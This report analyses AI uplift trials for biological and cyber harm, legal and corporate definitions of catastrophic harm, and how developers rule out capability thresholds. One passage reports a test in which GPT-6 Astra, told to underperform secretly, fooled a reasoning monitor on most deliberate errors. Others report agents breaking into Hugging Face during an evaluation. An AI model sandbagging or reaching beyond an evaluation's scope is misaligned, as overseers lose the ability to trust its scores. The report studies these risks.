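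In newer tests, models must make decisions that are already made for them in a question set. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked what to do next. The best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, met 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that agents often had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it. The criteria reward agreement with the laboratory's decision, so an equally sensible alternative experiment might get a low mark. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a similar test of 100 routine tasks with raw data, because tests built from images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary results.

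### Trials in which people write plans

The early uplift trials used written plans, which are safer and cheaper to test than laboratory work.

In a RAND study published in 2024, teams planned a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) reports that the study had only 15 teams and that graders found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI trial from around the same time, in which 100 participants showed at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy from GPT-4. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because RAND tested models from the summer of 2023 and GPT-4 dates from the same year.

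Anthropic's 2025 trial had a different result. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Gupta and colleagues, in their comparison of earlier trials, list multiples of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, report that Anthropic's concern about the Opus 4 result contributed to its decision to release that model with stricter safeguards, a step the company called "precautionary and provisional".

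These multiples compare rubric marks, not numbers of successful attacks, and in groups this small one or two strong planners could change them noticeably. If the control group averages 40% of the available marks, the multiple cannot exceed 2.5, even if every plan written with the model is perfect. A fixed multiple therefore becomes harder to reach as the control group improves. Anthropic had at least run a trial, whereas the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists none for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

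Gupta and colleagues, a team led by Amazon, ran a much larger planning trial with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The 139 participants in the biology part had taken a college biology course but had not completed a degree in the subject. They planned an attack by a lone attacker with $7,500, meant to cause at least 100 casualties. At first, 49 of them had an unreleased frontier model and 90 had only the internet. The next day, 45 of those 90 revised their plans with the model. The experts who graded the plans did not know which ones were made with the model.

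The team counted uplift as "material" only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its range, the rise was statistically significant, and it appeared in both the new and the revised plans. The biology plans did not meet these criteria, although the graders judged the model's instruction expert-level in 19% of the cases they rated. Only the radiological plans met them, and Amazon added safeguards and retested the model before wider release.

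This rule is demanding, because a model that was excellent at creating plans but useless for improving them would fail it. However, the design makes uplift easier to find in one respect. Nobody spent a second day revising a plan without the model, so any improvement that came from having more time counts as uplift from the model. This makes the lack of material uplift in biology slightly more convincing.

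### Trials with computer tasks and laboratory work

The trial by Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds, did coding and other long tasks. With models, the novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The headline figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio.

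On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, while experts scored 22%. This comparison may overstate the novices' ability, since the study gave them ample time. Models working alone often scored higher than novices with models, so some novices presumably ignored good advice or never asked for it. Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no indication that safeguards had caused them difficulty. The study's main weakness is that all the written answers came from ten people, who may not be typical of novices.

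Laboratory trials are rarer. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. While preparing the study, the researchers noticed that an earlier model's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have.

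The largest laboratory trial, by the research group Active Site, is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. The participants worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using safe stand-ins. They had a fully equipped laboratory, received only safety and AI training, and could not ask other people for help.

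Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) succeeded at all three core tasks, the main outcome, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial and estimated that AI raised success at a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

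The results give some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half the internet group managed it, so Jia and colleagues are probably right that some hands-on skills are a weak barrier. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if watching someone do a task is the best way to learn it.

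*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, attributes some of the failures to the models. It examines a step that participants could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right materials from a supplied list. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but many had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method at their last attempt. Of those, 12 succeeded, a success rate of 41% for the hands-on part, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted as having the right materials and method.

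The models had often given wrong advice at this step, so a lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. But the 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been better than average in the laboratory. Some of those who chose wrongly might have failed there anyway.

### Why the results diverge

The table shows how much the results depend on the task, even when the same researchers ran the trial.

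| Trial and task | Without model | With model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, human pathogen questions | 10% | 41% | 4.0 | +31 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, virology questions | 5% | 28% | 5.4 | +23 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, long virology task with paper supplied | 58% | 53% | 0.9 | −5 points |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, laboratory procedure, first attempt | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | +40 points |
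| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.2 | +14 points |
| Hong and colleagues, three core laboratory tasks | 7% | 5% | 0.8 | −1 point |

One explanation is that models help more with answering questions on a screen than with physical work. A good answer completes the first kind of task, but someone with a good protocol still has to follow it for weeks without spoiling anything. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues complicates this explanation, because an important failure in the laboratory trial happened at the computer.

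Automation could also make hands-on laboratory skill less important. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that every AI agent tested beat the median expert at three computer-based biology tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots. In three checks in a real laboratory, the code from one model worked. An attacker would still need access to a robot.

Unlike experts, novices often can't spot a bad answer or ask a better question, so a test of what a model knows may overestimate how much it helps them. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. By contrast, junior researchers have successfully edited genes with the help of the AI system CRISPR-GPT, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. A trial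 of novices could therefore miss uplift to people with some training, who are fewer but start much closer to success.

The age of the models may account for the weak results of 2024, but Zhang and colleagues used many of the same mid-2025 models as Hong and colleagues and still got very different results. Age matters most when applying either result to the models of late 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found and cope better with badly written prompts.

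Some of the divergence may be chance. Only nine people in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks. If two more people in the model group had done so, that group would have been ahead.

### What a null result can rule out

A non-significant difference does not show that a model has no effect, because the data are compatible with every effect inside the confidence interval. For the core tasks in the Active Site trial, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The interval for the difference in success rates runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7.

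This is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virus-makers, but almost no evidence about whether they raised the success rate by half. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. So few people did that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

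A much larger trial would help, but it would need nearly 600 people in each group, all working in a laboratory for weeks, to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. Measuring intermediate steps is cheaper and gives more data, although someone who gets further through a protocol doesn't necessarily finish it. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that these trials should aim for detailed observation of how people use the models rather than statistical significance. Observation is probably the better way to find out why a model helps, but estimating how much it helps still requires a large trial.

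The difficulty of the task also limits what a null result can show. If most people succeed without the model, there is little room for improvement, and if almost everyone fails with it, a real increase in ability may not show up in the scores. Reflection AI ran a trial with 20 people, using another AI model as the baseline, and most participants scored zero. This result can't distinguish a model that doesn't help from one that helps a lot but not quite enough for people to score.

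Averages can also hide a few people who benefit enormously. Suppose a model would enable one novice in a hundred to finish a dangerous project. A group of 77 novices would have a 46% chance of including no such person. This wouldn't matter for most products, but when a single success could be catastrophic, the rare user may matter more than the average one.

The null result in the laboratory also covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project, which made the trial easier than a real attack. But participants could work only during their four-hour sessions and could not get help from anyone, while a real attacker might have more freedom. It is hard to tell which differences matter more.

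Null results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight-week Active Site trial, and the results came out six months after it ended. Developers therefore often have to judge a new model without a comparable trial. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell below the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological risk. But it said the same level of testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models and urged Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants.

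## How large a harm must be to count as catastrophic

To judge whether uplift is dangerous, a developer has to decide how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic. Companies and legislatures have set this minimum at very different levels.

### The main definitions

OpenAI has one of the highest floors, since "severe harm" in its *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That floor may change, because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, which no longer fitted the systems it was building. But *Path to Astra* shows that OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

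California's floor is much lower but comes with more conditions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

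- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed this final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). An earlier version set the floor at 100 deaths (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). California's bill also started higher, with a floor of more than 100 deaths in July 2025 (summary by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection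 Committee, 2025).

The European Union has two definitions, one for assessing risks in advance and one for reporting harm afterwards. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic risk", and they can show they comply by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the Code, describes systemic risks as those that could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It sets no minimum death toll or financial loss. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four systemic risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

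The Act's reporting definition of a "serious incident" covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to someone's health, as quoted in draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025). A guide by the vendor Standard Intelligence lists the other grounds as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

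| Definition | People | Money | Single incident? | Model's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not required, but OpenAI tracks only harms that are immediate or beyond remedy | Frontier AI enables a plausible path to the harm |
| SB 53 and final RAISE Act, catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Required | "Materially contribute", through one of three listed behaviours |
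| EU Code, systemic risk | No number | No number | Not required | The risk stems from the model's advanced capabilities |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | "Serious harm to property", with no figure | An incident or malfunction | "Directly or indirectly leads to" the harm |

OpenAI's floor is higher in some respects, but it also counts economic damage, whereas the state laws count only property damage. A collapse in trade that cost $300 billion but destroyed no property would be severe harm under OpenAI's definition, yet it might not be a catastrophe under California's law.

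The definitions also differ in the ratio of their financial thresholds to their human ones. SB 53 sets its thresholds at $1 billion or 50 casualties, which is $20 million per person. OpenAI's figures imply very roughly $100 million per person. METR's template for smaller developers suggests thousands of deaths or billions of dollars, which is closer to $1 million per person. The drafters probably didn't intend these ratios as exchange rates, but a purely financial harm is much more likely to qualify under METR's wording than under OpenAI's.

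### Three test cases

The following invented cases show which clauses matter.

1. A criminal tells a frontier model to disrupt a payments network, and the model carries out the attack by itself. The network is down for four days, which costs businesses $3 billion. Nobody dies.
2. A novice uses a model's expert-level help to make a chemical weapon and kills 60 people with it.
3. Models working without human supervision defraud ten million people of $200 each, or $2 billion in total.

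| Case | OpenAI | SB 53 and RAISE | EU systemic risk | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion outage | No: too little damage | Unclear: lost sales may not be property | Yes: cyber offence | Probably: a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 60 deaths | No: too few deaths | Yes: more than 50 deaths, chemical weapon | Yes: chemical threats | Yes: one death is enough |
| Ten million frauds | No: too little damage | Probably not: no single incident | Probably: harmful manipulation | Unclear: each loss is small |

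Losses from the outage easily exceed the $1 billion threshold in the state laws, and both laws list unsupervised cyberattacks among the behaviours they cover. Both define property as tangible or intangible, so wiped records would probably count, but a court might decide that lost sales were not property. If a faulty update written by a model had caused the same outage, the laws would probably exclude it however large the losses, because an unintended error is neither a cyberattack nor a crime.

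In the EU, the word "irreversible" is hard to apply because the network recovered after four days. But AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* includes cyberattacks among the major cybersecurity breaches that developers must report under the Code. According to the law firm BCLP, developers have five days to report a serious breach and two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure.

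The 60 deaths meet the threshold in the final state laws, provided the model did more than repeat public information, but would not have met the earlier minimums of 100. The type of weapon matters even more than the number of deaths. If the attacker had used the model's advice to build an ordinary bomb, the attack would not qualify even with 600 deaths, because the model would have done none of the three things the laws list. The EU's reporting rule has no such list, so the bombing could still count as a serious incident if the model's advice indirectly led to it.

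The chemical attack falls below OpenAI's floor, but the company's framework would probably still rate the model High. That level covers meaningful help for novices in creating known chemical threats, however many people a particular attack kills.

The frauds meet almost every condition in the state laws, which mention "theft by false pretense". They don't qualify because the $2 billion loss has to come from a single incident, a term neither law defines. If one criminal had launched all ten million frauds as an automated campaign, a state could argue that the campaign was one incident. That argument wouldn't work for thousands of unrelated criminals using the same model, although the victims would lose just as much.

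### Arguments for and against a high floor

OpenAI's main argument for a high floor, given in a footnote to the framework, is that it gets the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI similarly promises a "sharper focus" on the risks that matter most.

A high floor also means fewer false alarms. Suppose a developer can test for five ways a model might kill thousands of people and 95 ways it might do less damage, and each test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a safe model has a 23% chance of setting off at least one alarm in the five tests, but a 99% chance in all 100. A developer who delayed release after every alarm would delay almost every model, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. However, the developer could run all 100 tests and respond to the lesser harms with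 something milder than a delay. False alarms are therefore a better argument for graded responses than for leaving smaller harms out.

The main objection to a high floor is that harms accumulate. An attack that kills 60 people is far below OpenAI's floor, but one such attack a week would kill more than 3,000 people in a year. It would take a billion frauds of $200 each to cause $200 billion in damage. Even then, they might not meet OpenAI's separate requirement that the harm is felt immediately or that no feasible measure can prevent or repair it. Fraud losses build up over months, and a company could close the criminals' accounts in the meantime.

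OpenAI does consider accumulated harm in some areas. It worries about High cyber capability partly because models could increase the volume of existing cyberattacks, and it mentions the frequency of terror attacks for biology and chemistry. It is hard to see why volume should matter for hacking but not for fraud, unless it is because hacking could also cause a single enormous disaster.

Some harms are also difficult to express in deaths or dollars. A forged recording that changed the result of an election might kill nobody and cost very little. The EU Code can cover such harms because it has no numerical floor. METR's template for the Code lists freedom of expression, concentration of power and animal welfare as examples of what a developer might consider.

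The drawback of the EU's approach is that each developer has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have not been good at this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies it assessed below 25% for defining their risk tolerance, because they often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A broad definition without numbers makes companies consider more harms, but also makes those harms easier to dismiss.

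Defenders of a high floor can reply that companies handle lesser harms in other ways. OpenAI says its wider safety measures address many harms below the floor. This is true, but those measures have less legal force. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to it. A company can more easily weaken a fraud policy that is outside the framework.

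One compromise is to keep a high threshold for planning and use a lower one for reporting. SB 53 partly does this. If a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured because of it, the developer must report it to the state within 15 days. New York's law allows 72 hours. But the lower threshold doesn't cover misuse. If someone used a model's help to kill 40 people with a chemical weapon and injured nobody else, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it under either law, because the attack would fall below the catastrophic threshold.

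### How the floor affects which capabilities developers test

Developers design their tests around outcomes bad enough to count as catastrophic, so the minimum size of harm affects which abilities they look for. Under SB 53, for example, a developer has a reason to test whether a model could steal $1 billion in one operation, but little reason to measure how cheaply it could run small scams. The EU Code gives the developer a reason to look at both.

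OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it prioritises biological weapons tests and uses them as indicators for both. A model with unusual skill in chemistry but ordinary skill in biology could get too low a rating, even though chemistry was the skill that mattered in the attack that killed 60 people.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the company can measure it, however severe the potential harm. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked categories to a research list, explaining that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

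OpenAI has also written a second framework, with a lower floor for catastrophic harm, to comply with the new laws. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers, among other risks, those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. It also lists more harms than the *Preparedness Framework*, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. But its top two levels for biology and chemistry use the same descriptions as High and Critical in the *Preparedness Framework*, so a model doesn't reach them any sooner.

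Perhaps this is because a novice who can make a known pathogen might kill 60 people or thousands, so the same test works for both floors. OpenAI may also have found it convenient to reuse its existing thresholds. Either way, the floor seems to have had more influence on which harms OpenAI included than on how capable a model has to be in biology.

### Why frameworks disagree about persuasion

Persuasion is the clearest example of a capability whose classification changed when the definition of harm changed. While OpenAI was developing its first framework, Aleksander Madry told the US Senate that "individualized persuasion" was one of the company's four priority areas of catastrophic risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the new criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead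 restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations after release.

OpenAI did not specify which criteria persuasion did not meet. The most likely are severity and speed, because thousands of deaths are hard to trace to a propaganda campaign and the damage usually builds slowly. Persuasion also falls outside the state laws unless it is part of something they list, such as theft or extortion.

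The EU Code brings harm to democratic processes back into scope. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the Code lists it alongside major accidents as an example of systemic risk. OpenAI's second framework therefore covers election interference and influence operations, but the company calls this work "exploratory" and sets no capability levels for it. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three EU risks, but is still developing a way to assess manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release is often a better response than testing beforehand.

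Suppose a model's messages reach half of all voters and persuade 2% of those readers to switch from one candidate to the other. That would move 1% of the vote and change the margin by two percentage points, enough to reverse a one-point victory but not a ten-point one. A test could measure this persuasion rate, but the harm would also depend on how many people the messages reached and how close the election was.

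Even so, the same objection applies to many cyber tests, since the damage from an exploit depends on who uses the software, and developers run those tests anyway. Monitoring is also limited, because a company can look for manipulation on a service it runs but can't see how people use a model they've downloaded. For downloadable models, a test before release may be the only chance to find out how persuasive they are.

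## How AI companies write severity into capability thresholds

After a company decides how large a harm counts as catastrophic, it still has to describe, in terms its testers can apply, the ability that would make such a harm feasible. A few words in that description largely determine which models get stronger safeguards.

### The thresholds of four companies

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has one threshold for each field. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, instead lists outcomes the company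 wants to prevent.

| Framework | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps a novice create a known threat | Automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people | Develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without people, or invents and executes attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal |
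| Anthropic | Lower: helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon. Higher: helps expert teams cause damage far beyond past catastrophes | None |
| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Outcomes such as known weapons spreading to people with little skill | Outcomes such as the automated compromise of a well-protected company network, or widespread losses from scams |

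Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to describing a risk, because expected harm depends on likelihood as well as severity. Suppose poorly funded groups make ten serious attempts at a biological attack each year, and each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and a model that tripled the chance of success would add 200. Testers would have to estimate all these numbers, and the company would still have to decide whether 200 more expected deaths a year is "severe".

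Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes and writes scenarios that could lead to them, then assesses whether a model would make one of those scenarios possible. If the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk, the company commits to stop developing the model. This approach can cover harms that OpenAI leaves out, such as millions of small frauds. But it is harder to test, because an attempt to act out a whole scenario can fail at a step that has nothing to do with the model.

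### What would count as evidence in biology

OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science or engineering degree. The best evidence that a model has reached either threshold would be a trial in which such people complete safe stand-in tasks more often with the model than without it. Both descriptions exclude complete beginners, so a trial in which beginners fail does not show that a model is below either threshold. The laboratory trials described earlier recruited people with little or no laboratory experience, and some may have known too little to count as novices under OpenAI's definition.

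Testers have no published answers for a "novel" agent, so OpenAI asks models to predict the results of unpublished experiments. Accurate predictions show some of the understanding needed to design a new agent, but they don't show that the model could design one, because choosing what to make is a different skill from predicting how a given design will behave.

OpenAI also partly specifies which traits a novel agent must share with those in CDC's top class. The framework describes the severity of that class as "high mortality, ease of transmission" and mentions millions of deaths. A new non-contagious toxin would therefore probably not qualify, however deadly it was.

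A model can also reach Critical without helping an expert if it can use laboratory equipment to complete the full process of making a regulated or novel biological threat by itself. The direct evidence would be an automated laboratory that produced a harmless substitute without human intervention. Which threats count as "regulated" depends on government lists, so a model's rating could in principle change because officials added an agent.

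### What would count as evidence in cybersecurity

OpenAI uses "reasonably hardened" targets in its High level and "hardened" ones in its Critical level, but defines neither term. A tester could reasonably require a fully updated product with all its normal protections switched on. OpenAI's experts seem to have used roughly that standard with GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They had the model adapt its exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours.

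The term "end-to-end" appears in both the High and Critical levels. High requires a model to automate a whole operation, which could consist entirely of familiar techniques, while Critical requires it to devise and execute a novel strategy given only a high-level goal. Testers could get evidence for High from a simulated network with a planted route to the goal. For Critical, they would need a network without a planted route, and someone would have to judge whether the model's strategy was new or just a new combination of old methods.

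OpenAI presumably uses "all severity levels" in the threshold to mean that a model's exploits must extend to the most severe flaws. Read literally, the phrase would exclude a model that wrote exploits only for the most severe flaws. The framework also doesn't specify a severity scale, and under CVSS a disputed judgement about one flaw could decide whether the model had covered the top level.

"Without human intervention" is easier to test than "many", which has no number attached. In OpenAI's assessment of Astra, experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not give the model ideas or steer its research. These conditions were stricter than those in most security work with AI, where a person points the model at promising code and stops it from following dead ends.

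### Ruling a threshold out

To show that a model has crossed a threshold, testers need a convincing demonstration of the dangerous ability. They can rule the threshold out only if they have good reason to believe that nobody could get the model to do it, even with better tools and more time than the testers had. Testers can go months without meeting either standard, because the model has never demonstrated the ability but does well on every test meant to show that it lacks the prerequisites.

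As with CyberGym, a question set is more informative when a model fails it than when it passes. Suppose every model above a threshold would pass a certain quiz, but 60% of the models below it would pass too. A model that fails must then be below the threshold. If testers thought beforehand that a model had a 20% chance of being above it, a pass raises that chance only to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6), or 29%. After a pass, the company can no longer use the quiz to show that the model is below the threshold, but it has only weak evidence that the model is above it.

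Treating a model that may be above the threshold as dangerous makes sense when safeguards cost little compared with the harm they would prevent. If safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent an expected $5 billion in damage from a model above the threshold, they are worth adding when the chance that the model is above it exceeds 1%. If preventing the same damage required a long halt in development that cost $2 billion, the chance would have to exceed 40%. A company that counts its own costs will therefore add filters and monitoring on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence to halt development.

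The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let a model keep the company's ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* read the 2024 version as requiring an affirmative case that a model had not crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's framework requires less proof that a model is below a capability threshold. If a model's automated test scores stay below preset marks, the company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders, may conclude that the model is below the threshold. The committee can also order more testing, and staff are supposed to start on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross the threshold. In practice, OpenAI has often been more cautious than the framework requires, and has raised a model's safeguards because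 it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold.

For example, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an indicative threshold on four biology tests for the High level. Because Astra refuses some biology questions, OpenAI also calculated an upper limit on its score by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Score | Refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
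| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48% | 63% | 36% |

The tacit knowledge test has 60 questions, so a score of 63% means 38 correct answers, and the adjustment counts 16 refusals as correct too. If the model had guessed among the four options on those 16 questions, it would have scored about 70% and missed the threshold, but if it had answered them as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored about 86% and passed. The adjustment is sensible because an attacker might bypass the refusals, but training a model to refuse more can then make it look more capable.

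OpenAI concluded it should treat Astra as High "precautionarily", and said further laboratory trials might change that classification. It also thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated, meaning that models score too well on them for the results to distinguish one model from another.

Astra fell short of the thresholds on all four current tests for the Critical level in biology, and OpenAI concluded that this ruled the level out. It came closest on a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell would package, scoring 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary. It set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts, so a different panel might have led to different thresholds.

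Low scores also support a rule-out only if the model was trying to do well. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of those made by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform in secret. This weakens every rule-out that rests on a low score, though it isn't evidence that Astra deliberately underperformed in the biology tests.

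### From ASL-3 to the first High ratings

Anthropic made the first major decision based on rule-out reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards in its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These added filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, but Opus 4's results in its planning trial and other tests were too high to do so again. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and it kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

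OpenAI followed two months later. It had warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching its High threshold in biology, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, with High safeguards. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI started preparing for High cybersecurity capability before any model had that rating. In capture-the-flag exercises, where a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though each new model might be High. It released the first model it treated this way in February 2026, and dates its successive rounds of cyber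 safeguards from that release.

In each of these decisions, the company responded to doubt by raising safeguards without delaying a release for long, as the break-even calculation would predict.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's response to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was much more costly. The company limited the model to the defenders in Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, and the company stated in the model's system card that the policy had not required the restriction.

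No threshold required one of the strictest responses so far, which is a good argument against judging a company only by its thresholds. The lack of a threshold is also a weakness, because a company can lift a restriction that no rule requires without meeting any set conditions. Outsiders had no published description of the ability that led to the decision, or of the safeguards that would be enough to reverse it.

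### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI did have a cyber threshold, and on 7 August 2026 it had to apply the top level, Critical, for the first time, announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused some work and monitored the rest, added isolated test environments, and encrypted the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

OpenAI was also responding to an intrusion in July, when its agents, using a different model, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The company also held back its largest training run until 28 August. It estimated that its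 expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they are expected to pause the activity.

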